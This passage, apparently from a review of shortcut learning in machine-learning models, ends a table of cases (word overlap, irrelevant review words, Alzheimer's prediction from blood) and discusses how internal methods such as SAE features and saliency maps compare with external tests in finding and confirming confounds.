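| Alzheimer's disease from blood | SAE features | Not confirmed |
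| Hypotheses without premises | Partial-input test | Partly, by separate scores on easy and hard items |
| Word overlap | Patterns in the training data | HANS, where overlap often gives the wrong answer |
| Irrelevant words in reviews | Attention scores compared across datasets | Replacing the words |
| Text patterns found by UNMASK | A language model reading training examples | Edits that removed the pattern |

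Internal methods provided the first lead in five cases: hip fractures, the cancer microbiome, enzyme bias, predicting Alzheimer's disease from blood, and irrelevant words in reviews. In the COVID-19 study, saliency maps came second, but the researchers used them to decide which part of the image to edit. Knowing how the data was collected was often an equally useful start and required no access to the model.

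Internal analysis did not settle any of these cases by itself, partly because reliance is defined as the output responding to a change in the confound alone. In the three cases without confirmation, nobody had tested the original model on inputs where only the confound had been changed.

The table probably makes both approaches look more successful than they are, because researchers rarely publish saliency maps or external tests that reveal nothing. It also omits shortcuts that no method detected, which may include many that work equally well at every hospital.
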